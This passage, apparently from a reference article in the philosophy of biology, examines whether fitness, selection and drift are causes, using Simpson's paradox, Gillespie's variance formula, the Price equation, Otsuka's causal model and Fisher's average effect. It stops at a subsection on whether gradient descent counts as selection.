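What the fly experiments show depends on what counts as a cause. If it is enough that changing one thing changes another, the number of founders caused the wider scatter among the cages. By the same standard, the experiment at two temperatures is good evidence that differences in expected reproduction change populations, since the chromosome shares could hardly have changed in any other way. If causation requires production in Glennan's sense, the experiments do not settle the question, because individual flies do the mating, laying and dying in every cage. No breeding experiment could meet Matthen and Ariew's standard, which requires a fundamental process that would obey the same laws in reverse.

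Both sides expect warmth to change the chromosome shares, and both expect small groups of founders to produce populations that differ more from one another. They disagree about whether such results count as effects of selection and drift, so repeating the fly experiments would not settle the dispute. Experiments can answer related biological questions, such as whether long tails help widowbirds to mate, without a theory of causation that both sides accept. The general dispute is mostly about causation, though the parties do not always mean the same thing by fitness.

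Ramsey (2013), in *Can fitness differences be a cause of evolution?*, thinks causalists and statisticalists largely argue past each other because there are many concepts of fitness. Some are properly causal, while others seem to rest at least partly on purely statistical parameters. A statisticalist may be right about a concept of the second sort, but this has no bearing on whether fitness in general is causal.

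Abrams draws a similar distinction in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012). He uses "statistical type fitness" for a figure that researchers calculate from measurements of individuals in an actual population. If they count 150 young from 50 A's and 100 young from 50 B's, the averages of 3 and 2 cannot have caused those births, because they describe births that have already happened. The organisms' tendencies to leave about 3 or about 2 young existed beforehand, so they could have been causes. Abrams reasonably suggests that some statisticalist arguments are about the calculated figures, or about purely mathematical notions of fitness. But this does not refute Walsh and colleagues, who understand trait fitness as a forecast, not a record. They have to argue that the forecast does not track any property that could be a cause.

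Fitness that depends on population size might seem to give them what they need. Sober claims that an organism's fitness is "holistic" because it depends on causally independent factors such as population size, and this claim is Ramsey's main target. In the earlier example of A's that always leave 2 offspring and B's that are equally likely to leave 1 or 3, on average the A's gain on the B's in a tiny population but hardly at all in a larger one. If this advantage is part of an A's fitness, one could change its fitness by adding animals it will never meet on the far side of a lake. A property that changes without anything happening to the animal does not look like a cause of how many young it has.

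Otsuka answers a related objection by comparing fitness to the price of his car insurance, which his own driving affects even though it also depends on the records of many drivers he has never met. In the same way, a trait can be a cause of fitness even if the population also matters. This refutes the view that fitness must depend on the organism alone. The analogy is less helpful with the animals across the lake, because other drivers do affect his premium causally, through an insurer that collects their records and sets the price.

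A more direct answer is to deny that fitness depends at all on population size, which biologists write as *N*. *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*, mainly targets this supposed dependence. It argues that the philosophy of fitness has for decades rested on conceptual and mathematical errors, which statisticalists have used in their favour.

In the example, each A and each B can expect 2 offspring whatever the size of the population. Only the expected share of each type depends on population size. A causalist who identifies fitness with expected offspring number can therefore say that size changes the consequences of fitness and not fitness itself. But then the As and Bs are equally fit, so a difference in fitness cannot explain the As' expected gain in the small population. The causalist must either attribute the gain to some other cause, such as the Bs'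 more variable reproduction, or put that variability back into the definition of fitness.

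## Subdivided populations and the line between selection and drift

Denis Walsh uses the link between fitness and population size differently. He argues that which of two types is fitter can depend on how we describe the population, whereas a real cause would not depend on the description. Walsh (2007), in *The Pomp of Superfluous Causes*, claims that we can attribute a change in a population to selection or drift only relative to a statistical description. Walsh (2010), in *Not a Sure Thing*, supports the statistical view with a principle about causes. He argues there against any view on which differences in trait fitness cause populations to change, including the views of causalists who have given up the comparison with Newtonian forces.

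### Simpson's paradox and the sure-thing principle

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds in every part of a group reverses in the group as a whole. Suppose that doctors have 200 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill, and give a drug to 100 of them, mostly the mild cases:

| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 64 of 80 recover (80%) | 18 of 20 recover (90%) |
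| Severe cases | 4 of 20 recover (20%) | 24 of 80 recover (30%) |
| All patients | 68 of 100 recover (68%) | 42 of 100 recover (42%) |

Patients who took the drug did worse than those who did not, both among the mild cases and among the severe ones. Yet overall they did much better, because most of them had mild cases and were likely to recover anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* describes Judea Pearl's back-door criterion, a test that can help people decide whether to act on the figures for the whole population or for the subgroups. In this example they should use the subgroup figures, because severity affected both who got the drug and who recovered.

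Now suppose the drug causes the ten-point difference in each row, and the doctors give it to all 200 patients. They can expect 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe cases to recover, which is 50% overall. If nobody gets the drug, the figures are 90% and 30%, or 60% overall. The drug therefore lowers the chance of recovery by ten points in the whole group, just as it does in each half.

This is an instance of Pearl's causal version of the sure-thing principle. An action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup also raises it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The same holds for an action that lowers the probability. Without that condition, the principle can fail. If the doctors had sorted their patients by how ill they were a week after treatment, the drug could have moved many people from the severe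 group to the mild one. It might then have helped patients overall even if those who took it did worse within each group.

Walsh argues that causes obey the sure-thing principle and differences in trait fitness do not. He concludes that these differences correlate with changes in populations but do not cause them.

### Fitness and the size of a population

The example that is supposed to break the principle comes from the geneticist John Gillespie, who studied the effect of variance in offspring number in the 1970s. When each individual's reproductive luck is independent of the others', he put a type's fitness at approximately

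mean number of offspring − (variance in number of offspring / population size)

The approximation suits a population of fairly steady size, in which the mean number of offspring is close to 1. Variance is a disadvantage because bad luck reduces a type's share by more than equally good luck increases it. In the earlier example, A's always leave 2 offspring and B's leave 1 or 3. If one B competes with one A, B's share of the population falls from 50% to 33% if it leaves 1 offspring, but rises only to 60% if it leaves 3. In a large population the disadvantage is slight.

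Suppose that type 1 has a mean of 0.99 offspring and a variance of 0.2, and that type 2 has a mean of 1.01 and a variance of 0.4. Gillespie's formula then gives these values:

| | Groups of 5 | One group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.99 − 0.2/5 = 0.95 | 0.99 − 0.2/100 = 0.988 |
| Type 2 | 1.01 − 0.4/5 = 0.93 | 1.01 − 0.4/100 = 1.006 |

The types are equally fit in groups of 10. In smaller groups type 1 is fitter because its lower variance matters more, and in larger groups type 2 is fitter because its higher mean does. So if we treat 100 organisms as twenty groups of 5, type 1 is fitter in every group, but type 2 is fitter if we treat them as one population. The organisms are the same either way, so Walsh concludes that fitness cannot be causing the types' shares to change.

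Otsuka, Turner, Allen and colleagues (2011), in *Why the Causal View of Fitness Survives*, reply that Walsh disregards what population size represents in Gillespie's model and confuses ordinary probability with Pearl's causal probability. On the first point, Otsuka later explained that Gillespie derived his model for a population whose size is already fixed, so nobody can simply choose to enter 5 or 100. Geneticists since Fisher and Wright have worked hard to estimate the sizes of evolving populations, which would be pointless if size depended only on how we chose to describe a population.

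An example shows why the size is a matter of fact. Imagine many ponds, each with one A that leaves 2 young and one B that is equally likely to leave 1 or 3. As before, the A's average 53% of the young in a pond. But they are only 50% of all the young, because the ponds where the B left 3 contain more young.

If each pond has room for two adults and the young cannot leave, random deaths will bring each pond down to two, and about 53% of the surviving adults will be A's. If channels connect the ponds and all the young compete for the same places, about 50% of the survivors will be A's. A biologist can tell which case holds by watching where the young go, and can change the result by digging or blocking a channel.

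The same is true of Walsh's 100 organisms. If each group of 5 has its own five places, type 1 is expected to gain in every group and in the whole population, so there is no reversal. If all the young compete for 100 places, type 2 is expected to gain overall, even though type 1's expected share still rises among the young of each group of 5 when the parents are divided that way on paper. Groups whose type 2 parents happen to have many young produce more young than the others, so the groups' relative sizes change and the proviso in the sure-thing principle is not met. This reversal is therefore not evidence that fitness isn't a cause.

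The ponds also affect how we should interpret Gillespie's formula. In *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, Ramsey argues that the mean is the causal part of the formula, and that subtracting the variance term only converts the mean into an expected change in shares. He compares a population to a jar of coins, mostly pennies. If someone adds one dime and one penny every day, the share of dimes rises, although the numbers of dimes and pennies grow equally fast. (He also reports Thomas Hansen's 2017 finding that the formula wrongly omits the variances of the other individuals, an error Ramsey considers fixable.) On Ramsey's account, type 2 is fitter at every population size, by 1.01 to 0.99, so Walsh has no reversal of fitness to explain.

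This is a good answer to Walsh, but it makes the effect of variance look more like pure arithmetic than it is. In a closed pond, when a B has three young, they crowd one another. If we count only offspring that survive to adulthood, an A has about 1.07 on average and a B about 0.93, so the A's advantage appears in the ordinary mean. Competition for space produces that advantage.

Dong, Cai and Zhao say that interactions between individuals and accidental associations due to genetic drift can both produce Simpson's paradox without a confounder, meaning a common cause such as the severity of the patients' illness. A reversal can therefore be a sign that individuals affect one another, as the young in a crowded pond do.

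Northcott (2010), in *Walsh on Causes and Evolution*, rejects Walsh's premise that causal relations must be the same in the parts as in the whole. According to Otsuka, Northcott argues that this holds only for causes whose effects add up. Other causes can have larger, smaller or opposite effects in different circumstances. Watering a plant helps it in dry soil and harms it in waterlogged soil, but it is a cause in both. Similarly, high variance in offspring number may matter a great deal among five competitors and hardly at all among a hundred.

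The 2017 statement of statisticalism by Walsh and colleagues cites Northcott's paper but does not mention the 2011 reply or answer its point about population size. Statisticalists could get some help from Marshall Abrams and Ramsey, two causalists who pointed out in 2013 that scientists may choose which population to study. Abrams cited studies of selection in humans that pooled several subpopulations to increase statistical power.

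Otsuka accepts that researchers make this choice, but he thinks that whether it is a good one depends on facts about nature, because pooling is legitimate only if the same causal structure holds throughout the pooled population. He imagines a "population" of Americans whose first names begin with T, the kangaroos of Queensland and his three goldfish. One could calculate exactly how its average height changed over a generation, but the models that biologists use to predict evolution would not apply to it.

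### Warm years and cool years

The second argument for model-relativity does not depend on population size. Walsh and colleagues imagine 10 organisms of type H and 10 of type T, which reproduce asexually once a year and then die. In a warm year each H leaves 6 offspring and each T leaves 4, and in a cool year the numbers are reversed. An eight-year study covers six warm years and two cool ones. A warm year multiplies the ratio of H's to T's by 1.5 and a cool year divides it by 1.5, so the ratio ends at 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, whatever order the years come in. The H's have risen from 50% of the population to about 84%.

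Over the eight years, the H's averaged 5.5 offspring and the T's 4.5. If these averages are their fitnesses, the H's were fitter and their rise was expected, which makes it a case of selection. But suppose that warm and cool years are equally common in the long run. Both types then average 5 offspring and are equally fit. On this description, the H's rose only because the eight years were an unrepresentative sample, which makes their rise a case of drift.

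Walsh and colleagues think both descriptions are correct. The first predicts what happened in these eight years and shows what this population has in common with others whose types differ in fitness in the same way. The second should predict other eight-year periods better. They add that such an uneven run would be unlikely, although if each year is equally likely to be warm or cool, six or more of the eight will be of the same kind about 29% of the time.

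The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the case is not put into a formal model. Population geneticists commonly use type recursions, equations that calculate each type's share of the population from the shares in the previous generation. In these models, fitness values represent selection, and drift is the random sampling of a limited number of individuals. If the types are equally fit, the possible results of sampling form a bell curve centred on the current share.

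The weather produces a very different distribution. Suppose there are places for 1,000 adults and each type starts with 50%. If the types are equally fit, sampling will typically move H's share by about 1.6 percentage points in a year, and the chance of a move of ten points or more is less than one in a billion. But the weather moves the share to 60% or 40% every year, before any adults are sampled. The correct distribution therefore has two narrow peaks, at 60% and 40%, with almost nothing in between. To reproduce it, a modeller who uses type recursions must let the fitnesses change with the weather. E. R. Dempster published a pioneering analysis of such cases in 1955.

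Choosing a smaller population size would not make the model fit. With 25 adults, sampling would typically move the share by ten points, but about 31% of the time the share would still end up within two points of where it started. In a habitat large enough for a million adults, sampling would hardly affect the shares, but a warm year would still take the H's from 50% to 60%. The H's shares in neighbouring valleys would also rise and fall together if the valleys had the same weather, whereas sampling would move them independently. Biologists could use any of these differences to tell the two processes apart.

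The Price equation does not force the same choice. One version divides the change in a population into a part due to the expected numbers of offspring and a part due to departures from them, which counts as drift. In the first warm year, the share of H's rises by 0.1, and the equation multiplies this by the average number of offspring, 5, to give 0.5. A theorist who takes the weather into account expects 6 offspring from each H and 4 from each T, so the whole 0.5 counts as selection. A theorist who expects 5 from each treats the extra offspring of the H's and the missing offspring of the T's as departures, so the whole 0.5 counts as drift.

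The equation does not determine which expectation is right. The encyclopedia suggests that a theorist may treat the weather as selection if they can predict it and as drift if they cannot. It adds that Alan Grafen, a proponent of the Price equation, regards this flexibility as a merit, because the drift term can cover kinds of randomness that type recursions cannot treat as drift.

### How much depends on the description

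The choice that the Price equation leaves open is mostly about how to use the word "drift". Suppose a theorist represents each year's weather by the toss of a fair coin and so predicts the two peaks correctly. She can call the result drift because the types do equally well in the long run, or fluctuating selection because they do not do equally well in any year, and her predictions are the same either way. If by "drift" she instead means that H's and T's have equal prospects every year and only random sampling separates them, she has a different model, and it is wrong about this population. Walsh and colleagues need two correct models that disagree about what happened, but here the theorist has either one model with two names or two models, one of which is false.

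Some model-relativity remains, because we can't say how much of the rise of the H's was due to selection and how much to drift until someone specifies what counts as expected. This is a serious problem for the orthodox view that the equations measure the separate contributions of selection and drift. Usage also varies among modellers. Abrams (2024), in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift*, points out that some models include drift in one part and omit it from another, and that some omit it even though they treat the population as finite. He concludes that no fixed set of assumptions goes with drift or with its absence.

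Whether a process counts as drift can also depend on the trait considered without depending on how anyone describes the process. Otsuka's example is a predator that catches lizards without regard to the thickness of their skin but may catch slow ones more often. If skin thickness and speed are unconnected, the predator samples indiscriminately with respect to skin thickness but discriminately with respect to speed, and both are facts about the lizards and their predator.

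The strength of drift in a given trait is also something an experimenter can change. In Otsuka's model, if offspring inherit the trait perfectly, the variance of the change in its average is

(variance of trait × variance of offspring number) / (*N* × mean offspring number²)

where *N* is the size of the population. Take 100 organisms, half of each type, and score one type 1 and the other 0, so that the trait has a variance of 0.25. If offspring number has a mean and a variance of 1, the result is 0.0025, and the share typically moves by about five percentage points. Suppose that an experimenter exposes the organisms to hazards that strike both types alike, and thereby raises the variance of offspring number to 4 without changing its mean. The typical movement is then ten points.

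Walsh wrote in 2007 that the only apparent difference between the two sides is that causalists call certain statistical parameters causes, while the statistical interpretation "withholds that particular honorific". Northcott agrees and infers that the dispute is more about the theory of causation and explanation than about biology.

On an interventionist theory, model-relativity does not rule out selection as a cause. If someone heats the H's and T's surroundings in what would have been a cool year, each H leaves 6 offspring instead of 4, each T leaves 4 instead of 6, and the share of H's rises instead of falling. This happens whether a theorist counts the change as selection or as drift. A statisticalist can still rely on the exclusion argument, but that argument is no stronger because the population can be described in two ways.

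## Whether the mathematics of evolution contains causal claims

A theorist can use the Price equation to count the same rise as selection or as drift because the equation is an algebraic identity, which holds for any numbers one puts into it. Statisticalists think that the central principles of population genetics are all like this. They argue that if anyone can prove these principles without knowing why organisms live or die, the theory built on them does not describe causes. Otsuka and other causalists reply that biologists predict evolution with different equations, and that these depend on assumptions about causes.

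### Deriving the Price equation and Li's theorem

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation by comparing two groups, which we can think of as parents and offspring. Sort the parents into types. Let *q* be a type's share of the parents, and *q*′ the share of all offspring that descend from that type. Let *z* be the type's value for some trait, and *z*′ the average value among its offspring. The change in the population's average is then

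Δ*z̄* = Σ *q*′*z*′ − Σ *qz* = Σ (*q*′ − *q*)*z* + Σ *q*′(*z*′ − *z*)

The second step only subtracts Σ *q*′*z* and adds it back. If *w* is a type's average number of offspring and *w̄* the average for the whole population, then *q*′ = *qw* / *w̄*. Putting this into the sums gives the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. E is the average over the parents, and Δ*z* is *z*′ − *z*. Biologists usually read the first term as selection. The second term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation.

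To apply the equation to the worked example, score each A as 1 and each B as 0, so that the average score is A's share of the population. The average of *w* × *z* is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, and the product of the averages is 2.5 × 0.5, or 1.25. The covariance is therefore 0.25. All the offspring resemble their parents, so the second term is zero and A's share rises by

0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1

If one in six offspring of A's mutates into a B, the first term is still 0.1, but the second term becomes −0.1 because the offspring of A's now average 5/6 instead of 1. A's share therefore stays at 50%.

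Li's theorem, which Matthen and Ariew made the centrepiece of their case in 2002, follows when the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. If offspring have the same fitness as their parents, then

Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*) / *w̄*

With a variance of 0.25 and an average of 2.5, this gives a rise from 2.5 to 2.6, the same as the version of Fisher's theorem used earlier.

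Both derivations use only shares, averages and the definition of fitness, with no mention of causes. Matthen and Ariew were therefore right that Li's theorem is true of growth, whatever its cause.

Some biologists consider this generality a defect. Frank reports that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared the Price equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the other team, which is always true but doesn't help. Frank had called the equation a mathematical tautology, but he meant that it expresses the same change in another form. He thinks such a restatement is valuable if it makes further derivations easier or reveals a hidden relationship, as the analysis of variance does in statistics. This is a good defence of the equation as a tool, but it does not give the equation causal content.

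### Traits that spread by association

In the earlier example, the A's have a harmless marking that always accompanies their keen eyesight. The marking's covariance with fitness is 0.25 and its share rises by 0.1, the same as for eyesight. Geneticists say a gene hitchhikes when it spreads this way because it lies close to a useful gene on the same chromosome.

Changing the two traits would have different effects. If an experimenter painted over the markings, the A's would still leave 3 offspring each and the B's 2. If the experimenter instead gave the B's keen eyesight, the B's would leave 3 as well, and the proportions of the two types would stay the same. Counting offspring in the original population could not reveal this difference, because the two traits always occurred together.

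In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka list other ways the covariance can mislead. A trait and fitness may both depend on a third factor, as tail length and mating success in widowbirds might both depend on diet. The covariance can also be zero despite selection on the trait, if selection on an associated trait cancels it.

A statisticalist can accept that the marking spread from 50% to 60%, as a model that gives marked animals a trait fitness of 3 correctly predicts. The difficulty for the statisticalist arises when the marking is no longer associated with keen eyesight. If mating reshuffles the genes until marked and unmarked animals have equally good sight, the marking will stop spreading, while keen eyesight will continue to spread. A biologist has to know which trait was helping the animals to foresee this.

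### Otsuka's causal model

Otsuka also objects that the Price equation cannot predict anything. To calculate the covariance for an actual population, one needs to know how many offspring each parent left. Anyone who knows this, and knows that offspring resemble their parents, already knows the make-up of the next generation. The equation therefore describes a change that has already happened, and in his view it does not explain that change.

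This objection is fair when the calculation uses recorded numbers, but statisticalists understand trait fitness as a forecast. Someone who expects the A's to average 3 offspring and the B's 2 can use the equation to predict, before any young are born, that the A's share will rise by about ten percentage points. Statisticalists then have to explain why the forecast should be right, since the algebra gives no reason to expect last year's averages to recur.

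Bouchard and Rosenberg claimed that Li's theorem and Fisher's theorem follow from a causal principle, which is that if one population is fitter than another in some environment, it will probably be larger at some later generation. Otsuka thinks this was the right kind of answer but that they never gave the derivation. It is hard to see how an exact equation could follow from a principle that doesn't quantify "fitter" or "probably".

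He does not accept Matthen and Ariew's claim that comparisons can never yield quantities. Repeated comparisons on a balance are enough to establish a scale of weight. In 2010 Günter Wagner similarly constructed a numerical measure of fitness from contests between two genotypes in which one increases its share. But these contests compare growth rates, so they do not explain how an organism's physical traits produce its fitness.

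*Causal Foundations of Evolutionary Genetics* (Otsuka 2014) starts from a causal graph of an organism's life. In the simplest version, without sex or mutation, an arrow runs from a parent's genes to its trait, and another from that trait to the parent's number of offspring. Another path runs from the parent's genes to the offspring's genes and then to the offspring's trait. The model assumes that these are the only connections, that the environmental influences on different variables are independent, and that every effect is linear, so each extra unit of a cause adds the same amount to its effect.

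Write *G* for the total contribution of an organism's genes to its trait *Z*, and *W* for its number of offspring. The graph then corresponds to three equations:

*Z* = *G* + environmental influences

*W* = β*Z* + other influences

*Z*′ = *G* + the offspring's environmental influences

The number β is the causal effect of the trait on reproduction: how many more offspring a parent would have if an intervention increased its trait by one unit. If the environment is the same on average in both generations, the change in the average trait is Cov(*W*, *Z*′) / *W̄*. Offspring number and the offspring's trait are connected only through *G*, so their covariance is β × Var(*G*), and

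Δ*Z̄* = β × Var(*G*) / *W̄*

This is a version of the breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict the results of a round of selection. They normally write it as

response = *S* × *h*²

Here *S*, the selection differential, is Cov(*W*, *Z*) / *W̄*. It is the parents' average trait, counting each parent once per offspring, minus the average of the whole population. The heritability *h*² is Var(*G*) / Var(*Z*), the proportion of the trait's variance that is due to genes. In Otsuka's model *S* equals β × Var(*Z*) / *W̄*, so multiplying *S* by *h*² gives the same result as before.

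Otsuka illustrates the model with lizards whose thick skin helps them regulate their temperature. Suppose that skin thickness has a variance of 4, that genes account for half of that variance (a heritability of 0.5), that each extra unit of thickness adds 0.5 offspring, and that lizards average 5 offspring. The selection differential is then 0.5 × 4 / 5 = 0.4, and the average thickness should rise by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 units in the next generation.

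The model also predicts what happens after an intervention. If someone warms the habitat until each unit of thickness costs 0.25 young instead of adding 0.5, and the average stays at 5, the thickness will fall by 0.1. Otsuka's second intervention is to remove the same number of young from every parent, whatever its skin. Taking away 2.5 from each halves the average to 2.5 but leaves β at 0.5, so the rise doubles to 0.4. (Removing half of every brood would have no such effect, because it would halve β as well.)

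The assumptions about causes matter because the breeder's equation can fail even when all the numbers in it are correct. Suppose that skin thickness does not affect reproduction. The environmental half of its variance comes from food, and for each unit of thickness that food adds, it also adds one offspring. The covariance between thickness and offspring number is then 2, as before, so *S* is still 0.4, *h*² is still 0.5, and the equation predicts a rise of 0.2. But average thickness will not change, because the young inherit their parents' genes but not the effects of their parents' food.

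The example also illustrates Samir Okasha's point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, that two positive covariances do not guarantee a third. Parents with thick skin have more young, and their young have thicker skin than average, yet the covariance between a parent's offspring number and its offspring's skin thickness is zero. A biologist could measure that covariance directly, so the failure of the breeder's equation does not show that statistics can never be enough for a prediction. It does show that the biologist needs to know which statistics to use, and the causal graph gives a reason for the choice.

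### When the terms of the Price equation stand for causes

Okasha and Otsuka ask when it is legitimate to treat the terms of the Price equation as the contributions of separate causes. Their test is to imagine removing one cause, changing as little else as possible, and to compare the result with what actually happened. The term for that cause passes if it equals the difference between the two outcomes.

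In the example with mutation, A's share stayed at 50%. It would have risen to 60% if no young had mutated, so mutation made a difference of −10 percentage points, which matches the second term of the equation. Without selection, every parent would have had the average of 2.5 offspring, and with the same mutation rate A's share would have fallen to about 41.7%. Selection therefore made a difference of about 8.3 points, whereas the covariance term is 10.

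Another form of the equation gets selection right. It uses the covariance of fitness with the offspring's average trait instead of the parents':

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*′) / *w̄* + average of Δ*z*

The first term is now 0.083, which agrees with the test, but the second is −0.083, which no longer matches the effect of mutation. Neither form agrees with the test for both causes, because the A's have more young than the B's and so more opportunities to produce mutants. The two contributions add up to the total change only if fitness does not covary with the change from parent to offspring.

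The test itself depends on causal assumptions. Giving every parent 2.5 offspring isolates the effect of selection only if the number of young a parent has does not affect how accurately it passes on its traits. Okasha and Otsuka describe a gene that increases fertility but also makes its bearers move to a place with high radiation, where more of them die and their offspring have more mutations. This behaviour affects both fitness and inheritance, so the terms do not represent separate mechanisms.

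Individuals without offspring cause a further problem for the second form, because they have no average offspring trait to enter. Price treated them as if they would have transmitted their traits perfectly. For a causal analysis, Okasha and Otsuka prefer the trait value that these individuals' offspring would have had if there had been any, but nobody can observe this directly.

Similar difficulties arise when biologists divide the covariance into between-group and within-group parts. Take two herds of 50 deer each, in which fast deer leave 3 offspring and slow deer leave 2. If 80% of one herd is fast and 20% of the other, the herds average 2.8 and 2.2 offspring. The total covariance of 0.25 divides into 0.09 between the herds and 0.16 within them, so the between-herd part is more than a third of the total. Okasha and Otsuka deny that this part is selection between groups in the usual sense.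 A fast deer would leave 3 offspring in either herd, so no deer benefits from its companions. They contrast this with altruism, in which an animal's sacrifice helps the rest of its group. The between-group covariance may be the same in both cases, but moving an animal from one group to the other changes how many offspring it can expect to leave only if the group affects its members.

### Fisher's average effect as an intervention

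Fisher intended his fundamental theorem to describe only the part of the change in average fitness that is due to natural selection, not the total change. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, quotes Price as saying that people misunderstood the theorem because they overlooked this. The theorem may therefore contain a causal claim even if Li's theorem and the Price equation do not, although its simple version for separate generations uses the same arithmetic as Li's.

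Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, separates this part from the rest with the same algebra that gives the Price equation. Let *p* stand for the frequencies of the genes, *p*′ for their new frequencies, and *b* for their average effects on fitness, including a constant for the background level. Then

change in average fitness = *b* × change in *p* + *p*′ × change in *b*

where one adds up the products for all the genes. Fisher attributed the first part to selection and the second to changes in the environment and in the genes' surroundings. In the worked example, being an A instead of a B adds 1 offspring, and A's share rises by 0.1, so the first part is 0.1. If crowding then reduces everyone's offspring by 0.1, the second part is −0.1. Average fitness remains at 2.5, although selection has contributed exactly what the theorem requires.

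Frank considers the equation purely descriptive until one adds further assumptions. He still thinks Fisher's use of it anticipated the modern method of asking what would happen if one factor changed and the others did not, and he extends this idea to learning algorithms. He concedes that a causal interpretation nearly always involves a subjective choice, and that many people reject Fisher's. Selection changes gene frequencies, which can change the genes' average effects, so treating the change in average effects as background leaves out some of what selection does.

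Fisher's average effects are more directly connected with intervention. He distinguished the average effect of a gene from its average excess, which is roughly the difference in a trait between organisms with one version of the gene and those with the other. The excess is a correlation and can reflect anything else that tends to accompany the gene. Fisher described the average effect as the change that would follow if an experimenter replaced one version with the other. Later geneticists often defined the average effect instead as a regression coefficient, the slope of the line that best predicts the trait from the number of copies of one version.

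In 1985 the geneticist Douglas Falconer found that the two definitions of the average effect can disagree. Suppose that 40 organisms have two copies of version *a*, 40 have one *a* and one *b*, and 20 have two copies of *b*. Changing an *aa* organism to *ab* adds 3 units of height, while changing *ab* to *bb* takes away 2. If one picks a copy of *a* at random and replaces it with *b*, there are 80 copies in *aa* organisms and 40 in *ab* organisms, so the average result is

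(80 × 3 − 40 × 2) / 120 = 1.33

The regression slope is only 0.86.

Lee and Chow (2013), in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, explain the gap by a condition that Falconer had overlooked. Fisher required the replacements to leave intact the rules by which genes combine into organisms, such as the mating system. Lee and Chow express these rules as a ratio: the square of half the share of *ab* organisms, divided by the product of the *aa* and *bb* shares. It equals 1 under random mating and 0.5 in this population. To keep it constant, an experimenter making small changes must convert four *aa* organisms to *ab* for every three *ab* organisms converted to *bb*. The average result is then

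(4 × 3 − 3 × 2) / 7 = 0.86

which is the regression slope.

The agreement depends on genes being independent of the environment. If organisms with *b* tend to live where food is plentiful, the slope will include the effect of the food, but replacing *a* with *b* will not move an organism to where there is more food. Lee and Chow prefer the experimental definition for this reason. They also think it is what Fisher meant, and point out that he used the word "cause" and its derivatives at least seventy times in a 1934 paper.

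Their result weakens the statisticalist argument from the form of the theorem, because a regression coefficient can equal the effect of an intervention, and Fisher interpreted it that way. But the mathematics does not require this interpretation. Where genes and environment are independent, both definitions give 0.86, so a statisticalist can make the same calculation and interpret the number only as a regression slope.

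### Whether the causal assumptions belong to the theory

Statisticalists can reply that all these models contain causes only because their makers assumed them. Otsuka, for example, assumes causal links between genes, traits and offspring, then derives an equation that breeders were already using. He admits that this shows only that his causal assumptions are sufficient for the equation, not necessary, though he thinks it very unlikely that one could do without them.

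A formula that Okasha and Otsuka give suggests that, for the breeder's equation, one can. They expand the Price equation into

Δ*z̄* = *S* × *h*² + leftover covariance + average change from parent to offspring

The leftover covariance is the part of the covariance between a parent's offspring number and its offspring's trait that the parent's own trait does not account for. In the case of the well-fed lizards it is −0.2, which exactly cancels the predicted rise. If the last two terms are zero, the breeder's equation follows. That these terms are zero is a statistical assumption, and a statisticalist can make it without drawing any causal arrows.

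Otsuka is still right that the breeder's equation is not a mathematical truth, because the well-fed lizards violate it. The equation needs an empirical premise, but that premise can be statistical. This fits the account of autonomous explanation that Ariew, Rice and Rohwer gave in 2015, but not Matthen and Ariew's stronger claim that the growth of fitter types is simply a matter of mathematics.

Otsuka's better argument is about how biologists use the equation. They choose a model that suits the population's mating system and way of life, check that its assumptions hold, and then estimate the numbers. He thinks statisticalists look only at the last step. The statistical premise gives a biologist no reason to expect the leftover covariance to stay at zero if the food supply changes, whereas a causal graph shows which changes would disturb it. Statisticalists can answer, as Lange does about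 statistical explanation in general, that an explanation need not explain its own premises. That answer is enough for explaining why skin thickness rose by 0.2 in an undisturbed population, but it doesn't help predict what warming the habitat would do.

Gildenhuys (2014), in *Arbitrariness and causation in classical population genetics*, defends a causal reading of classical population genetics, arguing that the theory does not violate some of Woodward's criteria for representing causes. He adds that the same criteria undermine some causalist positions.

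The variables in Otsuka's graph all describe the genes, traits, surroundings and offspring of individual organisms. He concludes that evolutionary theory can be causal even if populations as such cause nothing, and that the exclusion argument is therefore a distraction. But statisticalists already accept that Darwinian models of individual lives are causal. They could classify the graph as a Darwinian model and say that the breeder's equation derived from it does not represent the graph's causes.

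Otsuka thinks the dispute has lasted so long because both sides reduce the theory to slogans such as "the survival of the fittest" and then analyse the word "fitness", as if its correct meaning would settle whether the theory is causal. He prefers to examine how biologists build their models. His own model defines fitness as the actual number of offspring, a definition most philosophers avoid because they fear it would make the theory circular. He replies that the theory has to explain why a trait spreads, not why an organism survives. Saying that a trait spread because its bearers had more offspring is not a tautology, since the trait would not have spread if those offspring had not inherited it.

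His advice has worked well on particular equations. The derivations show which are identities and which need further premises, and no analysis of the word "fitness" could have shown that. But whether the breeder's equation still counts as a causal model when it is written without the graph depends on what we mean by a theory and its content. That is a conceptual question too, and Otsuka must answer it before he can say that the causes were in population genetics all along.

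## Whether gradient descent is a process of selection

Theorists have also applied the Price equation to the methods that train machine-learning systems. Whether those methods select anything is a separate question, which an example in Sober's *The Nature of Selection* helps to answer. Suppose that every child in a classroom reads at third-grade level. This is the result of selection if the school admitted only children who could already read that well, and of development if it admitted anybody and taught each child to read.

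In Sober's example, a school tests children and admits only good readers to a room. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads well. It does not explain why Sam, a boy in the room, can read, because he could read before the school tested him. To explain that, we need to know how he learned. Sober argued that natural selection likewise explains why a trait is common in a population, while an organism's inheritance and development explain why that organism has it.

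### What cumulative selection can explain

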